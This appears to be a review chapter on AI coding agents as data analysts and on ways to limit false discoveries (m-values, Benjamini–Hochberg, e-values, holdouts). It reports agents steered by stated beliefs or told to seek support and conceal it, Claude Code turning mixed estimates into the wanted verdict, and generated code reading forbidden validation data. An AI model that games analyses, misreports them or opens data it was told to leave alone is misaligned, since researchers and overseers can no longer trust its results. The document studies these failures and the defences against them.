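*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) tested whether stating opposing beliefs to AI agents (here, language models that write and run their own analysis code) can push them towards opposite answers. It used four questions, about the effects of immigration on support for welfare, coffee on health, social media on teenagers' mental health, and the balance between two groups of gut bacteria on body mass index. For each question, the researchers wrote two short paragraphs stating opposing beliefs from the literature. They gave each paragraph to 20 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, with an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. No paragraph asked for a particular result.

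Each agent worked for ten rounds. In each round it fitted ten statistical models, looked at the results and planned the next ten. It then chose one of its 100 models as its main finding. A second agent repaired errors in the chosen analysis, and a third passed or failed it. The results that follow come from the 137 of 160 analyses that passed.

For the immigration question, the researchers measured how much support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The average estimates of agents with pro- and anti-immigration beliefs were 2.0 percentage points apart. Among 42 human teams that had analysed the same surveys, the gap between the two sides was 2.8 points, so the agents' gap was 72 percent as large (calculated from unrounded figures). Opposing beliefs also produced different answers to the other three questions.

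Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among about 107 combinations of country and survey year, which broke any real link with attitudes to welfare. The two groups of agents still differed by 0.8 points. Both groups had the same shuffled data, so this gap must come from how they chose to analyze it.

The 72 percent figure is less secure than the gap between the agents, because the human benchmark is disputed. The benchmark comes from *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026), a study of 158 researchers in 71 teams. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reproduced its numbers but found a coding error that had in effect excluded 80 data points from four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. With the error corrected, the link between ideology and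 findings was no longer statistically significant. People may therefore be less biased on this question than the comparison implies.

### From the first round to the final choice

In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results on all four questions. The gap between their results widened as they explored, and again when each agent chose its final model.

The agents' notes show how a prior belief can steer exploration. Two agents ran a simple regression and got similar small, negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent recorded them as consistent evidence that immigration lowers support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent attributed them to other differences between countries and planned to adjust for those. Adjusting was good statistical practice, but the anti-immigration agent had the same reason to do it.

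Adjusting for stable differences between countries made a positive estimate slightly less likely on average. A single defensible step therefore didn't guarantee the wanted answer, but an agent with 100 attempts could keep taking such steps until one helped. How the agent measured immigration mattered more. Estimates tended to be negative when it used the number of immigrants already in a country and positive when it used the flow of new arrivals. The pro-immigration agents' odds of using the flow were 2.2 times those of the anti-immigration agents.

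An analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. A person who wanted a particular answer could afford to buy dozens.

### What the reviewers could see

The AI reviewer, GPT-5.4, passed 86 percent of the 160 analyses. Miao and colleagues also had people with doctoral-level training in statistics review 40 of them, with three reviewers for each analysis. Thirty-one of the 40 (78 percent) passed with at least two of their three reviewers. The experts often disagreed, and the average reviewer passed 69 percent.

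The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses. A reviewer that passed everything would have agreed on 31, so a pass from this AI reviewer is weak evidence that experts would approve. The human majority's verdicts are more important, and they support the main conclusion that most of these analyses look acceptable.

Both kinds of reviewer saw a structured summary of the chosen analysis, about as detailed as a published paper's, and judged whether a competent researcher could defend it. They did not see the other 99 models. Their answers could be correct without revealing that the agent had picked the result it was looking for.

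Written reports can also omit choices that are in the final analysis. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, compared the code and the reports from 204 AI analyses and 19 human ones of the soccer data. They could recover about 64 percent of the decisions in the AI's code and 53 percent of those in the human teams' code from the reports alone.

Human reviewers have sometimes noticed weaker methods. In *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, an earlier version of the human study, Borjas and Breznau reported that teams with strong views on either side got lower scores from their peers. Miao and colleagues found no significant difference in pass rates between agents with opposing beliefs, but they didn't compare either side with neutral agents, so strong beliefs could have lowered the quality of both sides' work equally.

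A reviewer who sees the whole process can catch more. Bertran and colleagues gave an AI auditor the full transcript of every run, including the code and intermediate results. It rejected 23 percent of runs with neutral instructions and 57 percent of those whose instructions pushed hardest for a supportive result. The runs that passed still leaned towards the wanted answer, though less strongly.

### When a stated belief did little

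Two other studies found that a stated belief had little effect. Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 analyses with four models on three data sets, and told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate. They told some agents that the hypothesis was probably false and others that it was probably true. The strongest instructions were to search for the most supportive analysis and not to mention this in the report.

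In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) used the same immigration surveys as Miao and colleagues. They ran two coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times under each set of instructions.

| Study | Instructions compared | Difference in results |
|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | Pro- or anti-immigration belief | Estimates 2.0 points apart |
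| Bertran and colleagues | Hypothesis probably false or probably true | Modest |
| Bertran and colleagues | Hypothesis probably false, or find the strongest support | Share of runs supporting it 34 to 66 points higher |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | No belief or anti-immigration belief | None detected |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | No belief, or select the results that best fit the hypothesis | Claude Code supported it in 18 of 20 runs instead of 2, Codex in 5 instead of 3 |

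The prompts may explain much of the disagreement. Miao and colleagues used a pro-immigration paragraph to tell the agent to approach empirical analysis from that perspective, and they began the instructions for every round by asking it to recall its perspective. This is much stronger than mentioning a belief once. Their agents also had to pick one model out of 100, while Alizadeh and colleagues averaged the estimates from all the models in a run, which would hide a biased final choice. But averaging can't be the whole explanation, because the written conclusions of Alizadeh and colleagues' agents hardly changed either. Newer models may also be harder to steer. Fixing the quantity in advance is a less likely reason, since Miao and colleagues still found a gap when they did so.

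Claude Code's reversal is worrying because its estimates hardly changed. Without the request for supportive results, it cited a decision rule it had set beforehand in half of its conclusions, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant. With the request, it did so in only 2 of 20. Most of the bias entered when the agent turned mixed estimates into a verdict, so a reviewer who checked only the estimates would have missed it.

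### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a measure of how unusual a reported result is among the analyses someone could have run. They call it the m-value, for "multiverse", a common term for the full set of defensible analyses. A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and asks how often chance would produce data this extreme. An m-value keeps the data fixed and asks how often another defensible analysis would produce a result this extreme:

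m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result ≤ t) and (share with a result ≥ t)

Here t is the reported result. The factor of 2 allows for results extreme in the other direction, as in a two-sided test.

To estimate the shares, the system has agents with supporting, opposing and neutral instructions analyse the same data, and it logs every model they fit. An AI reviewer removes the faulty models. Suppose this leaves 200 analyses of whether patients who live alone come back more often. Each has a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A Z-statistic above about 2 or below about −2 is statistically significant.

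A report from the hospital gives Z = 3.1, so its p-value is about 0.002. Only 4 of the 200 analyses reach 3.1, so m = 2 × 4/200 = 0.04. The result is highly significant, but it is among the most extreme 4 percent of the agents' results. If 60 analyses had reached 3.1, m would be 0.60, and the report would be typical.

If the 200 analyses were independent, the standard error of m would be 2 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 200) ≈ 0.02, so the true value could easily be 0.01 or 0.08. The real uncertainty is larger because models from the same agent resemble one another. Miao and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole runs instead of single models.

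For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues kept 4,392 of more than 6,000 models, at a cost of about $100. The middle 95 percent of the Z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could support a strongly negative or a clearly positive finding. They then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the human teams. If the human analyses were random draws from the agents' analyses, 5 percent should have m below 0.05, but 13.5 percent did. Among statistically significant results, 40 percent of the human teams' and 16.7 percent of the agents' had m below 0.05. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

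### Analyses the agents never try

The high share of small m-values shows that the human analyses were not random draws from the agents' analyses. Selective reporting would explain that, but so would a difference in habits between the humans and the agents. For example, about 20 percent of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that the agents never produced.

In the hospital example, suppose that specialists usually restrict the analysis to patients who could look after themselves before admission, but no agent does this. If the sample had included 50 more analyses with this restriction, and 20 of them had given a Z-statistic of 3.1 or more, the count would have been 24 out of 250, and m would have risen from 0.04 to 0.19. A conventional analysis would therefore have looked suspicious only because the model hadn't learned that specialists use this restriction.

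Agents do miss common methods. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 agents test six hypotheses about trading in an American stock fund, following an earlier study of 164 human teams. Every agent fitted a trend line by ordinary regression, and none used relative changes from one period to the next, which 58 percent of the human teams had used. Gao and Xiao note that the task's wording may have favoured a trend. *AI “Errors”* (2026) also compared AI models with 164 human teams. The models concentrated on a narrow set of analyses, and on complex tasks their estimates were systematically shifted from the human ones.

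The evidence on immigration is more mixed. Claude Code ran about three times as many models per attempt as the human teams in Alizadeh and colleagues' sample. But its main model normally included both the number of immigrants and the flow of new arrivals, which none of the sampled human teams' main models did. So agents can run varied analyses and still miss the ones people use.

Miao and colleagues checked their m-values by rebuilding the sample with GPT-5.4, and the two versions ranked the human analyses almost identically (correlation 0.93). This rules out a quirk of one company's model, but not habits that the models share. When Alizadeh and colleagues compared analysis choices, the two companies' agents resembled each other more than either resembled the human teams. The prompts for both of Miao and colleagues' samples also listed the same seven kinds of choice to vary, and such lists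 leave things out. Balaji and colleagues point out that a third of the 1,120 decisions Bertran and colleagues extracted from one set of runs didn't fit the predefined categories.

The opposite error is also possible. Agents with strong beliefs may add far-fetched analyses that pass a lenient review, and these analyses would make a selectively reported result look typical.

The m-value counts every analysis that passes review equally, so even with a perfect sample it would not measure whether a finding is true. The best design in the set gets a small m-value if few analysts use it and it gives an unusual answer. A small m-value is a good reason to ask why the analyst chose that analysis, but it is not enough on its own to reject the finding.

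### Finding the fragile choices

Running many agents can also reveal which choices a result depends on. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it grew by about 6.1 percent a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6 percent a year. This choice explained 95 percent of the variation in the agents' answers.

After reading written reviews from other AI agents, 42 percent of the agents changed their measure, but the spread of results stayed almost the same. When the agents saw the five top-rated reports, many adopted the methods in them, and the spread within some groups fell by 80 to 99 percent. Gao and Xiao attribute this to imitation. Some agents had measured trading volume in dollars and others in shares, and most agents in both groups switched to the other unit.

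They concluded that listing the choices once is better than having many agents rediscover them. In their next system, one agent lists the possible choices for a published study. Before anyone sees an estimate, a second agent rates each choice as valid, questionable or invalid and names the significance test. A third runs the combinations, and a fourth checks the code.

Gao and Xiao applied the system to ten papers from a management journal, at a median cost of $56 each. They counted a conclusion as surviving an analysis if the effect was statistically significant and in the published direction. For one paper, all 216 analyses gave an effect in the same direction, although it was about half the published size. For another, 78 percent of the analyses gave an effect in the opposite direction, and none supported the published claim. The papers rarely discussed the choices that most affected the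 results, and five made a specific claim about robustness that their own data did not support.

A count of surviving analyses can mislead in the same way as an m-value. One paper's conclusion survived 91 of 192 analyses, but in 90 of those 91 the supposed effect appeared before the treatment. The results also depend on which model runs the process. When a model from another company repeated the whole process, it reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. On one of the other four, it never proposed adjusting for a trend that had begun before the treatment, and the conclusion survived 46 percent of its analyses, compared with 10 percent of the first model's. Gao and Xiao sensibly recommend combining lists from several models.

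The same approach can also support a finding. Bertran and colleagues gave agents one human team's written method for the soccer data and let them decide everything it left unstated. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's estimate, so the unstated choices had not driven the result.

### Beliefs that come from training

A strategist in a data-mining system normally has no assigned belief, but its results can still depend on the run and the model. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that two runs with identical settings could reach different conclusions from the same data. It recommends repeating every analysis and using models from at least two companies. Some differences between models persist across runs. In Gao and Xiao's study, 87 percent of Claude Sonnet agents chose one standard statistic to measure market efficiency, and every Claude Opus agent chose another. A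 team that picks a strategist is therefore also picking methods, perhaps without realising it.

It is harder to establish whether a model's own beliefs bias its analyses. When Claude Code was assigned no belief, 19 percent of its immigration estimates were significantly negative and 4 percent were significantly positive, while the human teams' estimates were split almost evenly (22 and 19 percent). Claude Code's negative skew could reflect a belief from training, a habit of method or a better analysis, and the study doesn't show which.

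A belief from training could plausibly lead to the same process that Miao and colleagues observed. A model trained on medical papers that link living alone to readmission might accept a result that fits this link and look for a confounder when a result doesn't fit. But an agent that has to "recall its perspective" every round may just be playing a partisan scientist. In that case, the experiment measured how agents follow instructions, and a strategist without such instructions might show no comparable bias.

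An experiment that none of these studies ran could separate these possibilities. Researchers would first ask the model many times, as AutoDiscovery does, whether each of several hundred hypotheses is true, without assigning it any belief. They would then shuffle the relevant columns and have the model analyse each hypothesis. Since the shuffled data contain no real effects, estimates that consistently leaned towards the model's earlier answers would show that its own beliefs had affected the analysis.

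A strategist has few choices of analysis in subgroup discovery but many in AutoDiscovery, where it writes each test itself. A strategist can also abandon a question after a disappointing result. Miao and colleagues' agents could not do this, so experiments with a fixed question may understate how much a prior belief can steer an analysis.

*Inference after coding agents* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't require knowing what the model believes. It reruns an agent on many random subsets of the data to estimate how much more likely the agent is to choose an analysis when the result looks favourable, then corrects the reported statistics for that tendency. Unlike the m-value, the method doesn't need the agent's habits to match those of other analysts, because it compares the agent only with itself. It can't be used on a human analyst, because a person would remember the first attempt.

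## How can false discoveries be limited when the model picks the tests?

Even a model with no belief to defend will report false findings if it runs enough tests. Statisticians have long corrected for the number of tests, but the usual corrections assume that nobody chose a test by looking at the data it runs on. A model that gets feedback from earlier tests on the same data breaks this assumption with almost every test it proposes.

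### The false discovery rate

If a run links 20 groups of patients to readmission and 3 of those links aren't real, 15 percent of its findings are false. The false discovery rate is the average of this share over many repetitions of the whole procedure, counting a run with no findings as zero. Keeping the rate at 10 percent therefore doesn't guarantee that 90 percent of the findings from any one run are correct.

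The standard way to control the rate is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, from 1995. It sorts the p-values of all m hypotheses from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ k × q / m

where p₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest p-value and q is the target rate. It then reports the k hypotheses with the smallest p-values. Suppose a strategist tests 20 hypotheses with a target of 10 percent.

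| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.042 | 0.030 |

The other 14 p-values are all above 0.10. The fourth-ranked p-value is the last one within its limit, so the procedure yields four findings, including the third, whose p-value is above its own limit. An uncorrected 5 percent threshold would have yielded six findings.

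*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that the guarantee holds when the p-values are independent or positively related in a particular way. The hospital's groups don't meet this condition, because a high readmission rate among patients who live alone forces a lower one among everybody else, so the p-values from tests for high rates in those two groups are negatively related. A stricter version, Benjamini–Yekutieli, allows any relationship between the tests, but it divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 12 for 82,240 groups.

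### Why counting the tests is not enough

Suppose the 40 hospital attributes are unrelated to readmission and to each other, and each splits the patients about evenly. By chance, patients with a "yes" for any given attribute will still have slightly more or slightly fewer readmissions than those with a "no". The engine reports these 40 small differences. The strategist then proposes a risk score that gives a patient one point for each answer that went with more readmissions, and the engine tests the score on the same patients.

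The 40 differences average about 0.8 standard errors in size. Because the score makes them all point the same way, its link to readmission comes out at about

40 × 0.8 / √40 ≈ 5 standard errors

The score's p-value is less than one in a million. A correction for 41 tests would require a p-value of about 0.001, so the score passes easily even though it reflects no real effect. The correction is too weak because the strategist could have built any of 2⁴⁰ scores, more than a trillion, and the first 40 results determined which one it built.

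*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) separates this problem from ordinary multiple testing. Picking the best of several candidates and testing over many rounds both produce errors even on fresh data, but standard corrections can handle these errors by counting the candidates and rounds. Those corrections no longer apply when a candidate depends on earlier results from the same data.

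The effect is measurable in practice, though smaller than in the risk-score example. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, gave eleven language models experiments in which a randomly assigned treatment had no effect. Each model could revise its statistical adjustment over ten rounds after seeing the estimate and confidence interval. The models reported a significant effect in 11.1 percent of experiments, compared with an expected 5 percent. Their first analyses, chosen before they saw any outcome, found a significant effect in 7.5 percent, so the search accounts for only part of the excess.

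### Data the strategist has not seen

The simplest remedy is a holdout, which is data kept out of the search. The hospital could let the strategist explore 6,000 patients, have it name 20 groups, and test only those 20 on the remaining 4,000. Benjamini–Hochberg with m = 20 then corrects for the right number of tests, though it still relies on its assumption about how the tests are related. The strategist must not have seen the held-out patients' data or any published results based on it, and the hospital can use that data only once. If the strategist sees the 20 results and proposes 20 more groups to test on the same patients, the second batch has the same flaw as the risk score.

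A holdout also reduces the power to detect real patterns. In a group of 800 patients, for example, 18.5 percent might come back, compared with 15 percent overall. A test on all 10,000 records would give a p-value of about 0.002. The 4,000 held-out records would contain about 320 of these patients, and the same rate among them would give about 0.04. With 20 groups and a 10 percent target, a lone finding needs a p-value of 0.005 or less, so the hospital would miss this pattern if it tested only the held-out records.

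He and colleagues found that setting data aside for the search can lose more precision than the search gains. When the models used three of ten batches of data to find a good adjustment and the other seven to estimate the effect, the confidence intervals were 2 to 7 percent wider than with no adjustment on all ten. The researchers propose instead fixing the analysis of each batch before its outcomes are revealed. Those outcomes count as evidence but can change only the analysis of later batches. This method reduced false positives to 6.8 percent, about the level without any search. In experiments with a real effect, it made the intervals 13 to 17 percent narrower than with no adjustment.

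The proof behind this method relies on the treatment being randomly assigned, which isn't the case in hospital records. The hospital could still follow the method's order of steps by committing to an analysis of July's discharges before it knows which of those patients came back.

Some methods let an analyst use held-out data repeatedly by limiting what the analyst learns from it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes an algorithm that checks the analyst's hypotheses against the held-out data without showing the analyst the data directly. This protection eventually runs out because the number of bad hypotheses it can handle grows only with the square of the size of the held-out dataset, according to *The Generic Holdout* (2018).

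Sun and colleagues' system, REUSE, reveals even less. It tests proposed changes to an AI system on a fixed set of tasks and tells the proposer only which change it accepted, if any. It then corrects for every sequence of decisions the proposer could have seen. With eight candidates per round, there are 36 × 8² = 2,304 possible histories with two acceptances in the first nine rounds. If the overall error limit is 5 percent, each candidate in round ten gets an error allowance of about two in a billion.

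Large improvements can meet even this strict standard when there are thousands of test tasks. In runs of 200 rounds, up to 20.7 percent of the changes that competing methods accepted were not real improvements, compared with none of those REUSE accepted. REUSE's final systems performed within 0.04 percentage points of the best competitor's. Such sparse feedback would hinder a data-mining strategist more, because a model in that role often needs detailed results to generate its next hypothesis.

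### An error allowance, and a program that enforces it

Benjamini–Hochberg needs all the p-values before it can decide anything, while a strategist usually proposes tests one after another. Online procedures decide on each result as it arrives by spending an error allowance. One of them, LORD, reports test number t if its p-value is at most

αₜ = γₜ × W₀ + (α − W₀) × (sum of γₜ₋ₛ over earlier discoveries, made at times s)

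Here α is the target rate and W₀ the starting allowance. The γ's are a fixed sequence of decreasing numbers that add up to at most 1. Each discovery restores some of the allowance, and a long run of tests without a discovery makes the limit stricter. The procedure assumes that each p-value is valid and that the p-values of false hypotheses are independent of the rest.

*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) describes a research system built around LORD. Every test must go through a function that deducts from the allowance, and a program that bypasses this function won't compile. The system supplies the statistical test, so the model can't substitute a weaker one. Each hypothesis also gets its own slice of the validation data, fixed in advance, which keeps later tests independent of earlier results. But with 50 hypotheses, the hospital could test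 each one on only 80 of its 4,000 held-out patients.

Sargsyan simulated 2,000 hypotheses, of which 10 percent were real, with a target rate of 5 percent.

| | False discovery rate | Real effects found |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed 5 percent threshold | 41% | 64% |
| LORD | 1.1% | 29% |

LORD avoided nearly all of about 90 false findings, but it found only about 58 of the 200 real effects, while the fixed threshold found 128. LORD's false discovery rate was far below the target, so it missed more real effects than the target required.

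The proof checker Lean verified the central mathematics. For the version in which discoveries restore allowance, it verified a slightly weaker guarantee, which limits the expected number of false findings relative to the expected number of findings. The stronger guarantee for that version has been proved only on paper. The proofs also assume that the p-values are valid.

A separate experiment tested whether model-written code would read validation data it was supposed to leave alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 programs under each set of instructions and was always told exactly where the file was. With ordinary instructions, no program tried to open the file. When the prompt rewarded only validation accuracy and encouraged the model to load any validation data, every working program read it. Sargsyan then ran the same programs in an environment where the operating system had removed the file,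 and none could read it. The main system does not use this environment yet. The environment also can't hide public data that the model could load from a software library, though no program tried to do that.

### Evidence that accumulates

An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the hypothesis of "no pattern" is true. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, relate it to the money someone has after betting one dollar against "no pattern" at fair odds. The expected profit is zero if there is no pattern, so ending up with a large sum is evidence that a pattern exists.

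For a group of hospital patients, the bet could compare a readmission rate of 30 percent with the usual 15 percent. Each patient who is readmitted multiplies the fortune by 0.30/0.15 = 2, and each one who isn't multiplies it by 0.70/0.85, or about 0.82. If the true rate is 15 percent, the average multiplier is 0.15 × 2 + 0.85 × (0.70/0.85) = 1. A group of 100 patients with 30 readmissions has an e-value of about 1,340. A group of 100 with 22 readmissions, which gave a p-value of 0.04, has an e-value of about 1.1.

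The hospital can check such a bet after every patient and stop at any time. If there is no pattern, the chance that the fortune ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Stopping as soon as a p-value falls below 0.05 gives no such protection. E-values from successive experiments can also be multiplied together, as long as each new one is a fair bet given everything that came before.

E-values let a strategist choose its next test freely when that test uses new data or was already on a list that counts every candidate. An e-value for the 40-attribute risk score, computed on data from the patients used to develop the score, would be as misleading as its p-value.

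### A short list, named in advance

Wang and Ramdas adapted Benjamini–Hochberg to e-values. For a registered family of m hypotheses, their procedure, called e-BH, finds the largest k for which the k-th largest e-value is at least

m / (q × k)

and reports the k hypotheses with the largest e-values. The proof is short, as *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) shows. If the procedure reports R findings, each has an e-value E of at least m/(qR), so 1/R is at most qE/m. The share of findings that are false is therefore at most q/m times the sum of the e-values of all the false hypotheses. Each of those averages at most 1 and there are at most m of them, so the false discovery rate is at most q. No step depends on how the hypotheses are related, so overlapping patient groups cause no difficulty.

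The next table applies the rule with q = 0.10. The last two columns show how many of 100 patients in a group would have to come back, using the bet above for the e-values and an exact test for the p-values.

| Groups registered | Findings | E-value each needs | Readmissions needed, e-BH | Readmissions needed, Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82,240 | 1 | 822,400 | 38 | 35 |
| 82,240 | 20 | 41,120 | 34 | 32 |
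| 500 | 1 | 5,000 | 32 | 30 |
| 500 | 20 | 250 | 29 | 26 |

A strategist can therefore increase statistical power by limiting which groups the engine tests before testing begins. If it uses medical knowledge to choose 500 plausible groups, a lone finding needs 32 readmissions instead of 38 to count as significant. However, the search will miss any pattern outside those groups.

The benefit is lost if the strategist has already seen the data, because it could fill the list with the 500 groups that look strongest by chance. The correct value of m would then still be 82,240. The same applies if the strategist learned published results about these patients in training.

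Within the registered family, the strategist may look at results in any order and stop early. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* notes that the guarantee also covers a hand-picked set of k findings, provided each e-value exceeds m/(qk), and that p-values have no equivalent guarantee. This flexibility suits searches directed by a model. Chen and colleagues used e-values to certify genes in their simulated screen.

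The drawback is the two or three extra readmissions in the table. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that e-BH often achieves a false discovery rate far below its target, and so misses findings it could have reported without exceeding that target. Benjamini–Hochberg is the better choice when a team has trustworthy p-values and independent tests.

If the strategist can't produce its whole list at the start, an online version is available. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2026) mentions language models that generate hypotheses as a reason to develop such methods. The paper improves on a basic procedure called e-LOND, in which test number t needs an e-value of at least 1/(q × γₜ × (R + 1)), where R is the number of findings so far and the γ's are again fixed in advance. With γₜ = 1/(t(t +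 1)) and q = 0.10, the tenth test needs an e-value of at least 1,100 if there have been no findings and 275 if there have been three.

### Weights instead of exclusions

Weighted testing is a milder way to use the strategist's knowledge. It gives each hypothesis a weight, and the weights must average 1. Benjamini–Hochberg then divides each p-value by its weight, while e-BH multiplies each e-value by it. The hospital could give each of the strategist's 500 groups a weight of 50, which would leave about 0.70 for each of the other 81,740 groups.

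For a single finding, a favoured group would need an e-value of 822,400/50 = 16,448, which takes 33 readmissions in 100. An ordinary group would need about 1.17 million, which still takes 38. In this example, weighting keeps nearly all the benefit of the short list, and the engine can still report a pattern the strategist didn't list.

Someone has to fix the weights before seeing the test results, as *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence* (2026) specifies. *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) describes an exception for weights that are e-values from independent data, such as data from an earlier year's patients. Ideally the real patterns would get the large weights, but choosing the weights "remains a guess", according to *Improving the adjusted Benjamini–Hochberg method using e-values in knockoff-assisted variable selection*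 (2026). A language model may guess well, and if it guesses badly, the hospital loses some power to detect real patterns but keeps its error guarantee.

### Repeated attempts to refute one hypothesis

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that uses e-values to test one broad hypothesis in several ways. A language model derives a measurable consequence of the hypothesis and designs a test of it. Another copy rates the test's relevance, and a third writes the code and returns a p-value. The system converts the p-value to an e-value by a fixed formula, E = κ × p^(κ−1), where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. It multiplies the e-values together and stops when the product reaches 10, which corresponds to an error limit of 10 percent.

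One example tested the claim that the gene ZAP70 regulates an immune signal called interleukin-2. The numbers fit κ = 0.5. A test of protein interactions gave p = 1, so the evidence fell to 0.5. A test of gene activity across tissues gave p = 0.0088, which multiplied the evidence by 5.3, to 2.67. The next test produced no result, and the final total implies that this halved the evidence again. A test of rare gene variants then gave p = 0.00047 and raised the total to 30.78, enough to accept the claim.

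The guarantee depends on three conditions. If the broad claim is false, "no effect" must be true in every test. The model must design each test without having seen the data used in that test, so POPPER shows it only column names and descriptions. The decision to stop testing may depend only on results already obtained. Huang and colleagues also assume that the model's training was independent of the data, which is doubtful for the public biological databases they used.

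They created false hypotheses by shuffling columns and measured how often POPPER, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, accepted them.

| | False hypotheses accepted, three benchmarks | True hypotheses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10%, 8%, 9% | 64%, 58%, 59% |
| Without the relevance check | 13%, 34%, 30% | 61%, 90%, 72% |
| Combining p-values by Fisher's method | 31%, 26%, 17% | 74%, 80%, 65% |

The relevance check matters because an irrelevant test can succeed for reasons unrelated to the claim. The check was somewhat lenient, rating 85 percent of a sample of tests as strongly implied by the claim, while human raters agreed for 77 percent. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER accepted 78 percent of the false hypotheses on one benchmark. The mathematics was the same, so the model must have violated its conditions.

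POPPER limits the error for each hypothesis separately. If a strategist sent it 500 false hypotheses, it could accept up to 50 of them. e-BH could be applied to its final e-values, but accepting 20 of 500 hypotheses would then require an e-value of at least 250 for each. The system would have to keep testing each one long after the product of its e-values had reached 10.

### When fresh evidence is available

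*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the most direct test of e-values on discovery led by language models. In it, one model looks for patterns in another's behaviour, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English for certain dishes. The first model proposes a pattern and checks it by querying the second. Five existing approaches, which relied on the first model's own judgement of what it had found, had average false discovery rates between 40 and 100 percent.

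The researchers then used half of each approach's queries for discovery and half for new tests of the findings, and then applied e-BH. False discovery rates fell to around the 10 percent target, but true discoveries also fell, by an average of 36 percent. On some image tasks the false discovery rate stayed above the target, possibly because the model had stated some hypotheses too loosely to test properly.

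The paper's method, DISCO, tests hypotheses while it searches. It drops a hypothesis when the evidence goes against it and uses the queries to test others. In its strict form, the model that picks the next hypothesis receives only a rough range for each e-value, never the outputs. With this restriction, e-BH can set m to the number of hypotheses actually tested instead of a maximum fixed beforehand. The next table compares DISCO with an agent that adapts its queries and keeps a research log. "Confirmed" means that the pattern reappeared in 100 new queries with a p-value of at most 0.05.

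| | Text tasks: reported | Confirmed | False discovery rate | Image tasks: reported | Confirmed | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 7.5 | 4.0 | 27% | 8.1 | 3.5 | 53% |
| Agent with e-BH | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2% | 2.7 | 2.4 | 10% |
| DISCO | 7.4 | 7.1 | 0% | 7.1 | 6.9 | 1% |

(The estimated false discovery rate can be lower than the unconfirmed share because it allows for real effects too small for 100 queries to confirm.)

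With the same number of queries, DISCO found more confirmed patterns than the agent did without any correction. So error control doesn't have to reduce the number of true discoveries when the system can decide where to collect more evidence. A laboratory that can repeat measurements is in a similar position, but a hospital with 10,000 past patients can't query them again, and new patients arrive slowly.

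### Errors that no correction removes

All these procedures test whether chance could explain a pattern. Of the 800 patients who live alone and take ten or more medicines, 240 were readmitted. This pattern has an e-value of about 10²⁵, so it passes under any of the rules above. It would pass even if illness, not living alone, explained the readmissions, and more data would only strengthen the finding.

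Bad measurement has the same effect. If the table records only returns to the same hospital, patients who live far away and go elsewhere will appear to recover well. The corrections also don't show whether another defensible definition of readmission would change the answer, which is the kind of sensitivity the m-value measures.

A wrong null model, or account of what chance alone would produce, undermines the evidence. Suppose the table accidentally lists every patient twice. A group with 30 readmissions among 100 patients becomes 60 among 200, and its e-value rises from 1,340 to 1.8 million, enough to pass with all 82,240 groups registered. Sargsyan found a similar problem in a common test that treats overlapping samples of the data as independent. At the 5 percent level, the test gave false positives 37 percent of the time when there was no effect, compared with 4.9 percent for a valid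 replacement.

*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) recommends measuring how often the whole procedure produces a convincing result when there is no real effect. In its running example, a single attempt produces a convincing result 2 percent of the time when there is no effect and 90 percent of the time when there is one. A convincing result is then 45 times as likely if the effect is real. If the system makes 20 independent attempts and reports the best, the chance of a convincing result without a real effect rises to 1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33 percent, and the ratio falls to 2.7.

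The hospital could measure this by shuffling the readmission column and running the complete system, including the strategist, on the shuffled data. It would have to keep each patient's duplicate records together, because shuffling them separately would hide the fault. The check would also miss confounding, because shuffling breaks every link with readmission, including the link between illness and readmission.

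## What should be logged, and what can a log show?

The hospital can correct for the number of tests only if it knows how many there were, and a final report often leaves this out. A suggestion log supplies the number by recording every proposal the strategist makes in time order, including those rejected or never run, with the context and outcome of each.

### One entry, field by field

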